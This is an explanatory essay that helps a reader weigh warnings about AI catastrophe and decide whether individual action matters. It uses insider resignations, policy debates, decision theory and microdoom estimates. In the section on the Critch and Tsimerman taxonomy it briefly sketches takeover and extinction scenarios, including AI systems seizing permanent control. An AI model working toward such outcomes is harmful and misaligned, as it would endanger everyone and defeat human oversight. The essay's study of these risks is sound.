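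Another explanation is that frightened governments write rules only large companies can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this case against the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Freedom Bunker quotes his verdict, "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He argues that the established companies would write the rules and keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but none on the officials who would control the kill switch.

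Fear can also give companies a reason to rush. If a reckless rival is about to build something deadly, a careful company may feel obliged to build it first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This is the most persuasive of the three explanations, partly because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

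A motive alone proves little, because almost any claim about AI helps somebody. Le Pogam, for example, has his own AI company, which gives him a reason to dislike regulation. Evidence that executives privately laugh at the danger they advertise would be much more damaging, but insiders report the opposite. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. Both men share the worry, so they aren't neutral, but they are describing colleagues they worked with.

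Another test is whether the speaker sacrifices anything to act on a warning. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks while Google released four new ones, which makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's warnings as advertising. Amodei's support for legislation is harder to interpret. Anthropic waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models for research on later ones, and he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The facts fit both a distrustful reading, that Anthropic wants the government to slow its rivals, and a trusting one, that it can't wait that long alone without falling too far behind.

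If Anna decides that a speaker is self-interested, she should put less weight on anything she has to take on trust, such as what he claims to have seen inside the company, but his self-interest doesn't weaken an argument she can check for herself. Accusing speakers of self-interest is also a convenient way to avoid their arguments altogether. Zvi, who is himself worried about AI, wrote in *AI #189* in October 2026 that opponents were trying to stop the warnings from spreading mainly by attacking anyone connected with AI safety.

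### Listing the ways to die

It is hardest to judge a text that describes many ways for AI to kill everyone and recommends nothing. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a text of this kind. Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, sort the possibilities by who intends to kill:

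- **Nobody.** Robots with legal rights come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels become more profitable than farms, and people starve.
- **States.** Governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each attack crosses another line, and the machines go on fighting as the people die out.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen while keeping the vaccine for its own staff.
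- **Individuals.** A small group of people sets out to kill with the help of AI.
- **AI itself.**

Such a list can do harm. It frightens people, and a regulator can't do much with a warning that everyone might starve. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity has to block all five paths to extinction, and a reader who has just learned of them may decide that blocking one is pointless.

Lists can also distort estimates. Someone who gives each of five roads to catastrophe a 5% chance, and treats them as independent, gets a total risk of 23% (1 − 0.95^5). Adding another road can only raise the total, and a vivid story for each road may raise the 5% estimates too. Some people who are worried about AI refuse to publish scenarios, partly because AI systems learn from what people write.

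People who defend such lists reply that a problem has to be identified before it can be solved. Engineers routinely go through a machine part by part and write down how each part could fail and what would happen next, without being called doomers. The defenders also argue that people who see a danger should warn others even if they can't fix it themselves.

These comparisons are good but incomplete. An engineer's worksheet normally also has columns for the remedy and the person responsible, so listing the failures is only part of the job. Shouting about smoke works because there's a fire brigade. Nobody yet has both the means and the authority to deal with the danger from AI, so a person who raises the alarm about it can't leave the rest to professionals as confidently.

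Critch and Tsimerman say they wrote the stories because people in policy debates keep asking "But how?" Many worried people brush that question aside by saying that nobody can predict how a chess champion will beat them either, only that he will. Critch and Tsimerman think the question deserves a proper answer. Even if everyone at a meeting privately finds extinction plausible, the first person to mention it may look strange, and governments won't act on a danger that nobody can mention. Critch and Tsimerman hope that publishing the stories will build support for prevention.

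They also explain why they left out solutions, which they believe are plentiful. Any way of preventing omnicide gives someone the power to prevent it, and who should have that power is a political question. For example, stopping a small group from making a pathogen might require inspectors with access to every laboratory, and many people would object to that.

The stories are more practical than they look, because a reader can see where each chain of events might break. Requiring a human decision before every retaliation would prevent the drone war, and a law reserving enough land for food would prevent the famine. Critch and Tsimerman leave readers to work this out, which is fair to ask of the policy staff they wrote for. For those readers, the taxonomy isn't doomerism, but someone who saw the five stories on social media without the introduction could easily come away feeling helpless.

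### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

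CTech reproduces much of the thread. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they trusted nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack".

He urged other researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

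Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. When Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His support was more qualified than it sounded, since his timeframe runs to 2036 and Coxon's ends in 2030. Hubinger also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about the dangers, and that the industry should work together to pace the release of powerful models.

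Coxon's post had more than 150 million views two days after it appeared. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that the post was vague and offered no proof. Coxon named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass, and he published no emails or screenshots. A friend who reports on the arts had asked Forlini what to do about the impending apocalypse, and she couldn't find an answer in the post. She thought the post was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

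The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he revealed no secrets or specific wrongdoing.

Krietzberg was right, and Coxon more or less agreed. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was objecting to the race itself, which was no secret, so he had no documents to reveal. But he had also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so it was reasonable to ask him for examples.

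Forlini went too far in suggesting that he asked for almost nothing, since an agreement to slow down and a temporary ban are substantial demands. But she was right that he gave her friend nothing to do. He addressed his appeal to a few thousand researchers, but it got 150 million views, mostly from other people.

The complaint about self-interest hardly applies to Coxon. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which Forlini counted in his favour. He still had shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown would probably make those less valuable. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

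Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, spoke of a "catastrophic risk" on daytime television. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for his existing bill to require a kill switch in AI systems. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members, most of them Democrats, calling for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session of Congress, and a Democratic senator proposed a new committee on AI.

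The Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed no hurry. The House had four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

### Whether a warning needs a programme

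Forlini's prediction of more anxiety than change looks too gloomy. Coxon proposed no bill, but Lieu already had one and Sanders was working on another, and both used the post to promote their plans. So a warning can help people who have a programme, even if the person giving it doesn't. But Coxon had no say in which programme benefited. Members of Congress cited him in support of everything from a ban to "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

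It's hard to tell how much Coxon's post itself achieved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compares it with earlier warnings. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and it got 6.1 million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter that specifically asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Yet no earlier warning brought such a fast response from both parties. If a clear programme mattered most, the July letter should have had more effect than Coxon's post.

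Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference. By September most Americans opposed new data centres, and the public was already angry with the industry. He also describes the "availability cascade", an idea from economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. This can happen with true or false claims, so Anna shouldn't treat 150 million views as a reason to raise her estimate.

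Coxon's appeal to researchers may have had more direct results. By October, Zvi was describing a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept a view to themselves speak up once others do. He listed another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. Forlini had also suggested that a warning without documents might make it easier for other insiders to speak. Bills followed in Congress, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw the president's veto as a serious obstacle even after the Democrats won big in November.

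People worried about AI also accuse one another of having no plan. Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that a safety-minded company or country should stop building advanced AI, and that safety-minded employees should resign, whatever their rivals do. Alexander supports a global pause, but he objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues. The most careful people would then have left, and the outcome would depend on those who stayed.

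Zvi calls that Alexander's strongest point, but thinks resignations clearly help raise the alarm and that few people hold the extreme version of the view. Irving (2026) offers the missing plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. One company would stop its research on more capable AI and move the staff to safety and products. If its rivals didn't follow, it would start training again. This may not work, but it answers the complaint because the company knows in advance what it will do if nobody joins.

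### Climate doomism and hopeful pessimism

Climate activists had much the same argument years earlier. The climate scientist Michael Mann, among others, thought "doomism" was as harmful as denial. He made the case with two co-authors in the Washington Post in 2017, and at length in his 2021 book *The New Climate War*. He argues that resignation benefits fossil fuel companies, because people who think it's too late see no reason to cut emissions.

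In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), the philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends a kind of pessimism against this sort of criticism and distinguishes it from fatalism. A pessimist refuses to assume that things will turn out well, but can still work for a cause because it is right. The future is also uncertain, so nobody has grounds for complete despair. Optimism can be dangerous too, since people who expect a happy ending may see no need to help bring it about. In his 2022 essay on AI, "Death with Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expected failure but told people to keep working.

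Mann and van der Lugt can both be right, because Mann is criticizing people who say "it's too late", while van der Lugt is defending people who say "we'll probably fail, but let's try". The remaining psychological question is how many people can keep trying when they expect to lose, and experiments on frightening messages provide only part of the answer.

The comparison with climate change fails in several ways. Climate scientists have measurements and a well-tested theory, so Mann can show that a particular claim about methane or runaway warming is exaggerated. Nobody can show in the same way that a 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is too high.

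Climate damage also comes in degrees. Warming would roughly stop once people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air, and every tonne they avoid helps, so "too late" is almost never true of the whole problem. It could become true of AI, because later efforts might achieve nothing if a system took permanent control. A person who says "soon it will be too late" about AI may therefore be giving an accurate deadline. The demand to "tell us what to do" is also harder to meet in AI. Climate activists broadly agree that the world must stop burning fossil fuels, but Alexander and Zvi disagree about whether a careful company should stop work.

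The interests differ too. Oil companies spent years playing down the danger of their products, but the heads of AI companies talk openly about the danger of theirs. Mann's suspicion still applies in one respect. An AI company loses nothing if the public concludes that nobody can stop AI development, and it has much more to fear from people who are just as alarmed and want a ban.

### Four questions for a text, or for oneself

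Anna can use these questions on the next frightening thing she reads:

- What does the writer claim will happen, by when, and how likely is it?
- What would change the writer's mind?
- Who could act differently, and how?
- Who gains if people believe this, and what did it cost the writer to say it?

Hubinger states his claim well in his post, giving an event, a period and a figure that he presents as his own, but he doesn't say what would change his mind. He was hardly promoting his employer when he admitted that it had no plan. It would be silly to call him a fatalist, since he works on the problem for a living, but he doesn't ask anyone else to do anything about it.

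The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade*, an editorial about Coxon's warning, is much more cheerful. It gives no probability, and jokes that AI will have to get in line behind nuclear weapons and rising seas while people carry on, like a smoker who knows the harm. It describes nobody who could act differently, and nobody obviously profits from it. This is the closest of the three examples to doomerism, although its author doesn't seem frightened.

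In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei says who should act and how, down to the number of days a new model should wait. He says Anthropic will extend its own delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January, so at least one of his decisions depends on evidence. But he runs a company that the proposed law would affect, and has a great deal to gain or lose. Anna should judge the waiting period on its merits and get her estimate of the danger from somebody else.

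Then she asks herself the same questions. She has named an event, a date and a range, she has written down what would change her mind, and nobody is paying her. When she asks who could act differently, she thinks first of Congress, the companies and several billionaires, and only after a while of herself.

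## Why one person should act at all

Anna has one vote, a few spare hours a week and no influence over any AI company. When she considers acting on the risk, she thinks, "Nothing I do will change this." If she means that nobody can change it, she is probably wrong. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, points out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need extremely complex machines from a handful of factories. It thinks the US government could stop the race without much difficulty if it made that its top priority.

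More likely, Anna means that people could change the outcome together but that her own contribution is too small to matter. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually with examples such as voting, polluting and buying chicken.

### One letter in fifty

Suppose the office of Anna's representative counts the letters it gets about AI and changes its position at every fiftieth one. It might first agree to a briefing, then ask for a hearing, then back a bill. Anna doesn't know how many others have written, so her letter has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a change. Most likely she will spend an hour on it and change nothing.

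If fifty people in Anna's situation each spend an hour writing, their 50 hours produce one change of position on average. So Anna should write if she thinks a change of position is worth more than 50 hours of her time.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among several mistakes that people make in "moral mathematics". Suppose a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to other people in expectation ($100 × 300 million ÷ 10 million).

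In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applies the same reasoning to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after every 25 he sells. A shopper who buys one chicken then has a 1-in-25 chance of condemning 25 more to a factory farm, which comes to one chicken in expectation. A bigger crate would lower the chance and raise the harm in proportion, so the expected harm would stay the same. This proportionality doesn't hold for letters. If the office changed its position only at every two-hundredth letter, Anna's chance of triggering the change would fall to 1 in 200, but the change would be worth no more than before.

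Kagan also points out that whether a letter makes a difference depends on how many are sent, not on when it arrives. If exactly 50 people write, each letter is needed to make the office act. If 67 write, no single letter is needed, not even the fiftieth, because the next one would have had the same effect. So Anna's letter makes a difference only if the total, including hers, is an exact multiple of 50.

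Some of the things she might do have no obvious threshold. One conversation with a neighbour changes the public mood too little for anyone to notice. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current so slightly that the victim supposedly can't feel the change. He argues that there must be a threshold even here, with at least one switch making a noticeable difference. If each setting felt just like the one before, a victim who felt no pain at zero would still report none at a thousand. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has disputed such arguments, and even if Kagan is right, he hasn't shown how likely any particular conversation is to cross a threshold.

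### Buffers

Kagan assumes that the shopper has no special information. If a reliable caller told the shopper that the shop would sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, he would know that buying the 67th made no difference. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people usually do have such information, though it is less exact.

Budolfson's example is Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that one more sale won't cross that threshold. The spare shirts act as a buffer. Budolfson thinks meat supply chains have buffers at every stage, such as the out-of-date meat that shops sell for dog food. These buffers are smaller than Richard's, but he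 argues that their reliability matters more than their size.

Letters can have buffers too. Suppose the office acts only if it gets 50 letters in a month, and people write independently of one another. If about 10 other people write in a typical month, the chance that exactly 49 write this month, making Anna's letter the 50th, is less than one in a quintillion. If about 48 write in a typical month, the chance is 1 in 18, much better than 1 in 50. Anna's chance depends mostly on how close the office already is to acting.

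But you have to assume too much to get a figure like one in a quintillion. In an election with a million voters, the polls might put one candidate at 51%. If each voter independently has exactly a 51% chance of choosing her, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10^90. But polls can be wrong. If her true support is equally likely to be anywhere from 47% to 55%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 80,000. Budolfson grants that voters may not know enough for the first calculation to apply, but he thinks people who investigate supply chains do.

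Anna knows much less about her representative's mail than Richard's customer knows about the shirts. Letters also tend to come in bursts after alarming news such as the Hugging Face attack. Her chance may be well below 1 in 50, but she has no grounds for calling it astronomically small. It could also be higher, because according to 80,000 Hours, offices hear from almost nobody on most issues and often take one personal letter as a sign that other people are worried too. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye finds expected consequences a plausible reason to vote for policies that cut greenhouse gas emissions, and voting is closer to Anna's situation than shopping is.

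Buffers also can't eliminate the effect of letters. If fifty letters change the office's position, their separate effects have to add up to that change. Budolfson quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard making this point about people who cheat on gas rationing. So if the early letters have almost no effect, later ones must have more.

*When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) adds that a buffer large enough to excuse one person usually excuses a small group as well. If the office gets 10 letters a month and ignores anything under 50, ten friends who each spend an hour writing will waste ten hours, and it would be good advice to tell each of them not to bother. The paper suggests that this powerlessness may be just "a sad fact of life" and not a fault in a moral theory that recognises it. Anna can still look for forty more people, or for an office that is easier to influence.

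Budolfson also objects that an effect can fade before it reaches anything important. Ranchers who raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow won't change the size of their herds when the price moves by a cent. Similarly, Anna's letter might change her representative's position on a bill that fails anyway. She has to multiply her 1 in 50 by the chance that the new position matters.

Judging acts only by their effects also has an awkward consequence. Budolfson points out that factory farmers could make it harmless to buy their chickens by wasting so many that no single purchase affected production. By the same logic, constituents would have no reason to write to a representative who threw every letter away. Anyone who finds this absurd will want a reason for acting that doesn't depend on making a difference.

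### Duties that don't depend on making a difference

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that individuals have such duties, at least in the case of climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considers many moral principles and finds none that clearly forbids the drive, because its emissions cause no harm on their own. Some critics reply that an affluent person's emissions over a lifetime cause substantial harm.

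Sinnott-Armstrong thinks governments have to solve climate change and citizens should press them to. He is happy to go on driving while he campaigns for a law that would forbid it. By this reasoning, Anna can keep her chatbot subscription and write to her representative. But one more campaigner seems to make as little difference as one more driver, so he still needs something like the argument about small chances to justify campaigning.

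In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person can share responsibility for a harm without making any difference to it. So many aircraft took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz thinks the airmen were each accountable for the result anyway, because they deliberately joined in. On this view, AI researchers cannot excuse their part by saying "it's happening anyway", the phrase Jacob Coxon wanted his colleagues to give up.

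It is less clear what complicity means for Anna, who pays for a chatbot but doesn't set out to help build superintelligence. Budolfson adds that if buying a chicken makes no difference to a factory farm's production, it makes none to the farm's revenue either, so the shopper isn't supporting the farm. That argument is weaker for a subscription, because Anna pays the company directly rather than through shops and wholesalers. Complicity also mostly gives people reasons to stay out of something, so it might give Anna a reason to cancel her subscription, but not to write a letter.

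Nefsky gives Anna a better reason in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). She argues that, roughly, an act can help bring about an outcome if the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people do their part. Contrary to what people assume, the outcome doesn't have to depend on that one act. While the office is undecided and might get too few letters, Anna can help by sending one, even if it turns out that 67 people wrote. Once a bill has become law, another letter supporting it can no longer help it pass.

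This fits how people usually think about helping with a big job. But critics ask how an act can help to bring about an outcome without making it more likely. Anna also can't use Nefsky's condition to decide whether an hour is better spent on a letter or on something else, so she still needs to estimate the effects.

Giving each person an equal share of the credit is a poor solution to the problem, because it can justify helping where no more help is needed. Kagan borrows this objection from Parfit. Suppose five people save 25 lives together, but four would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, each could justify joining the rescue instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. A worried person could make the same mistake by joining the most popular campaign because it achieves the most, when a smaller one needs help more.

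### Leaving it to other people

Everyone may agree that letters work and still not write one. Suppose a change in the office's position would be worth three hours of time to each of 1,000 constituents. Fifty letters would take 50 hours to write and produce a benefit worth 3,000 hours. But if Anna's letter has a 1-in-50 chance of changing the position, it is worth less than four minutes to her, and it takes an hour to write. If she cares only about herself, she will not write, and will hope that fifty other people do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gets anything. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people act but each is tempted to leave it to others. If Anna counts the benefit to everyone, her letter is worth 60 hours in expectation.

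The bystander effect can stop people from acting even when they are willing to make an effort for others. In an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure. The voice was a recording. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. People feel less responsible when others could act, and in many situations they also take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

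People can easily make this mistake about AI. 80,000 Hours says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few people yet treat the issue as extremely important. A worried person will therefore mostly see others going about their business, and may conclude that those people know something reassuring. MIRI, the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, advises readers in *Take Action* not to assume that others have the problem in hand until they can see it for themselves. Anna can easily check by ringing her representative's office and asking how many people have been in touch about AI.

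### Why near-certainty weakens the case

How much anyone can achieve also depends on how likely catastrophe already is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an action lowers the log-odds by the same small amount d whatever the starting risk. The risk then falls by about p(1−p)d, because p(1−p) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities.

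| Risk of catastrophe | Fall in the risk | Fall if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25d | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09d | 0.09 percentage points |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01d | 0.01 percentage points |

The same push achieves 25 times as much when the risk is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%, so near-certainty of doom weakens the case for acting as much as near-certainty of safety does. Within Anna's range of 2% to 28%, a push achieves ten times as much at the top as at the bottom. But a low estimate doesn't rule out action. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* defends safety work on the basis of a 2.76% risk within 15 years, where a push achieves about a ninth as much as at 50%.

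The model makes sense if several things have to go right. Suppose humanity faces five independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of destroying it. Halving the risk from one of them raises the chance of surviving all five from about 3% to 4.7%, a gain of less than two percentage points. If that danger were the only one, halving its risk would raise the chance of survival by 25 points. People who are almost certain of doom usually believe humanity faces something like these five dangers, so they should expect any single remedy to achieve little.

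But some actions lower a high risk by more than a low one. Suppose a treaty has a 1-in-100 chance of succeeding and would remove the danger completely if it did. Working for it would lower a 90% risk by 0.9 points and a 10% risk by only 0.1, so the more pessimistic Anna is, the more she should do. How much an action lowers the risk may also depend on why the risk is high. There may be easy improvements to make if hardly anyone has tried to reduce it, but probably not if every known remedy fails.

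The formula can also mislead someone who is unsure of the risk. Suppose Anna said 50% because she thought the true risk was equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 99%. If she puts 50% into the formula, she gets 0.25d, but the average of its results for the three cases is only 0.09d. Nearly all of her influence comes from the middle case. Some safety researchers therefore advise people to plan for a world in which the outcome could still go either way, even if they aren't sure they live in one.

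### "Death with Dignity"

In "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky told people to keep working although he expected them to fail. He suggested that they ask how much an action would raise the log-odds of survival, rather than whether it would save humanity. He called the units "dignity". Raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% earns as much dignity as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, because both roughly double the odds. He joked that a project could earn dignity by doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%". The graph he had in mind is the one named in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

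Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was serious. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the answer to the last question were jokes. The colleague added that MIRI's researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. The five who had answered a survey the year before put the risk at between 66% and 98%.

*MIRI's Death With Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. Someone who wants humanity to survive, but believes nothing they do will make survival likely, may end up doing nothing. They could try to change their psychology, though people rarely succeed. They could change their beliefs by persuading themselves that some plan will probably work. Or, as Yudkowsky proposes, they could change their goal from survival, which is all or nothing, to raising the log-odds of survival, which they can do by a lot,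 a little or not at all.

Yudkowsky was particularly worried about wishful thinking. A pessimist may say, "We're dead unless this assumption is true, so I'll act as if it is." After a few such assumptions, the pessimist is making plans for an imaginary world. Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes that break ordinary moral rules, because people who propose them are often wrong about whether they would help.

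Taken literally, log-odds of survival are a poor goal. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first. Defenders reply that survival is still the real goal and that log-odds are a way of staying motivated from day to day.

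They don't motivate everyone. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". The alternative in its title comes from card games. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player acts as if one of them will turn up. This sounds more cheerful, but a player who relies entirely on one card is close to the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warned about.

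MIRI didn't give up, in any case. In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

### Microdooms

If humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, doubling it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but that affects more than eight billion people. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. Doubling a 0.1% chance of survival averts a thousand microdooms. Anna thinks half of the possible catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless, so by her estimate averting a microdoom saves an expected 4,000 or so lives and makes humanity slightly more likely to keep control of its future.

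Nikola Jurkovic used microdooms to estimate how much one more career in AI safety would reduce the risk. He started with 350 people in the field and supposed that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. He also assumed diminishing returns, so that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. On these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The arithmetic is right, since 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) is about 0.00005.

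The assumptions are much harder to believe. On Jurkovic's curve, the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about 10 of the possible 20 percentage points, leaving 10 for the next 99,650 people. If the field has 3,500 people instead of 350, one more career averts 5 microdooms. If the ideal workforce could also cut the risk by only 2 points, one more career averts half a microdoom. Jurkovic concluded that all his models gave at least one microdoom per career, but he also called them extremely naive. In one of them, a tenth of the people do 90% of the good. The average person then averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31, so an average can be a poor guide to what a typical newcomer would achieve.

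Anna can make a similar estimate for her letter. She keeps the 1-in-50 chance of changing the office's position, guesses that the new position has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding whether a bill passes, and guesses that the bill would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Multiplying these gives an expected benefit of 0.2 microdooms, or about 1,600 lives, for an hour's work.

Anna should be suspicious of such a large result. If a million people each wrote a letter with the same effect, they would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, which is more than the 12% she started with. Either later letters achieve much less, or her guesses are too high. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should heavily discount any estimate built on guesses. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined a charity's figures, the more unwarranted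 optimism it found. Anna shouldn't claim that her letter saved 1,600 people, but she can still use microdooms to compare two actions if she makes the same kind of guess about both.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose buffers reduce Anna's chance of changing the office's position from 1 in 50 to one in a million. By her other guesses, the letter still saves 0.08 lives in expectation, which is a lot for an hour's work. With eight billion lives at stake, almost any guess makes the letter worth writing. That should bother her, because a method that gives the same answer for almost any guess is a weak test of whether to act.

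Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Someone who chooses fanatically would give up a certain good for even the tiniest chance of a benefit, as long as the benefit was big enough. If Anna chose this way, a stranger could talk her out of her savings by promising to save a trillion lives by magic, and if she doubted him, he would only need to promise more.

The problem gets worse if future generations count. On one estimate, 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way. Averting a microdoom would then be worth 10^30 lives, and averting a trillionth of a trillionth of a microdoom would be better than saving 100,000 people for certain.

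Parfit explained why it is a mistake to ignore chances below some limit, such as one in a million. He imagined a nuclear reactor with many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Engineers who ignored every chance that small would soon have a catastrophe, because there are many parts, many reactors and many days.

Parfit's example also helps show how Anna's case differs from that of the stranger's victim. Her own contribution is tiny, but the danger isn't, and many small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people avert one microdoom each, together they cut the risk by one percentage point, and it would be odd to call that fanatical. The stranger's promise would almost certainly still be false if 10,000 people paid him. So Anna can ask whether the action would make sense if everyone in her position took it. If it wouldn't, she shouldn't do it merely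 because the possible benefit is enormous. She can also count only people alive today, which keeps the largest numbers out of her decision.

### Actions that make things worse

All these calculations assume that Anna knows whether her action lowers or raises the risk. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of averting 0.2 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 0.2. Its expected benefit is 0.04 microdooms averted, a fifth of what it would be if the action were certain to help. If the possible harm were three times the possible benefit, the action would do more harm than good on average (0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12). Enormous stakes don't change this, because they magnify the harm as well as the benefit.

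MIRI warns against the reasoning that "Something must be done, and this is something, so this must be done." It thinks unethical or manipulative behaviour is much more likely to backfire than to help. It also worries about research on making AI safe, because this often overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, though it expects some of the research to be worth the risk. An honest letter to a representative can't do much damage, but someone who joins an AI company to make it safer could do a great deal of good or harm, and may not find out which for years.

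## Choosing what to do with a job, money and spare time

Published lists of things to do about AI risk run to dozens of items, from ringing a senator to retraining as an engineer. Anna can't do them all, so she narrows them down in six steps:

1. She lists what she has: skills, money, free hours, and people who listen to her.
2. She writes down how she thinks humanity will avoid a catastrophe, if it does.
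3. She drops any option that could do serious harm.
4. She compares the rest in a common unit.
5. She tries the best one for a few weeks, as cheaply as she can.
6. She reviews the choice on a date she fixed beforehand.

Anna is an accountant at a hospital. When she goes through her diary, she finds ten free hours a week, rather than the few she had assumed. She can also spare $5,000 a year. People who would listen to her are another resource, and an easy one to overlook. She belongs to a group chat of forty hospital accountants who trust her judgement, and 80,000 Hours recommends explaining your views in groups like this.

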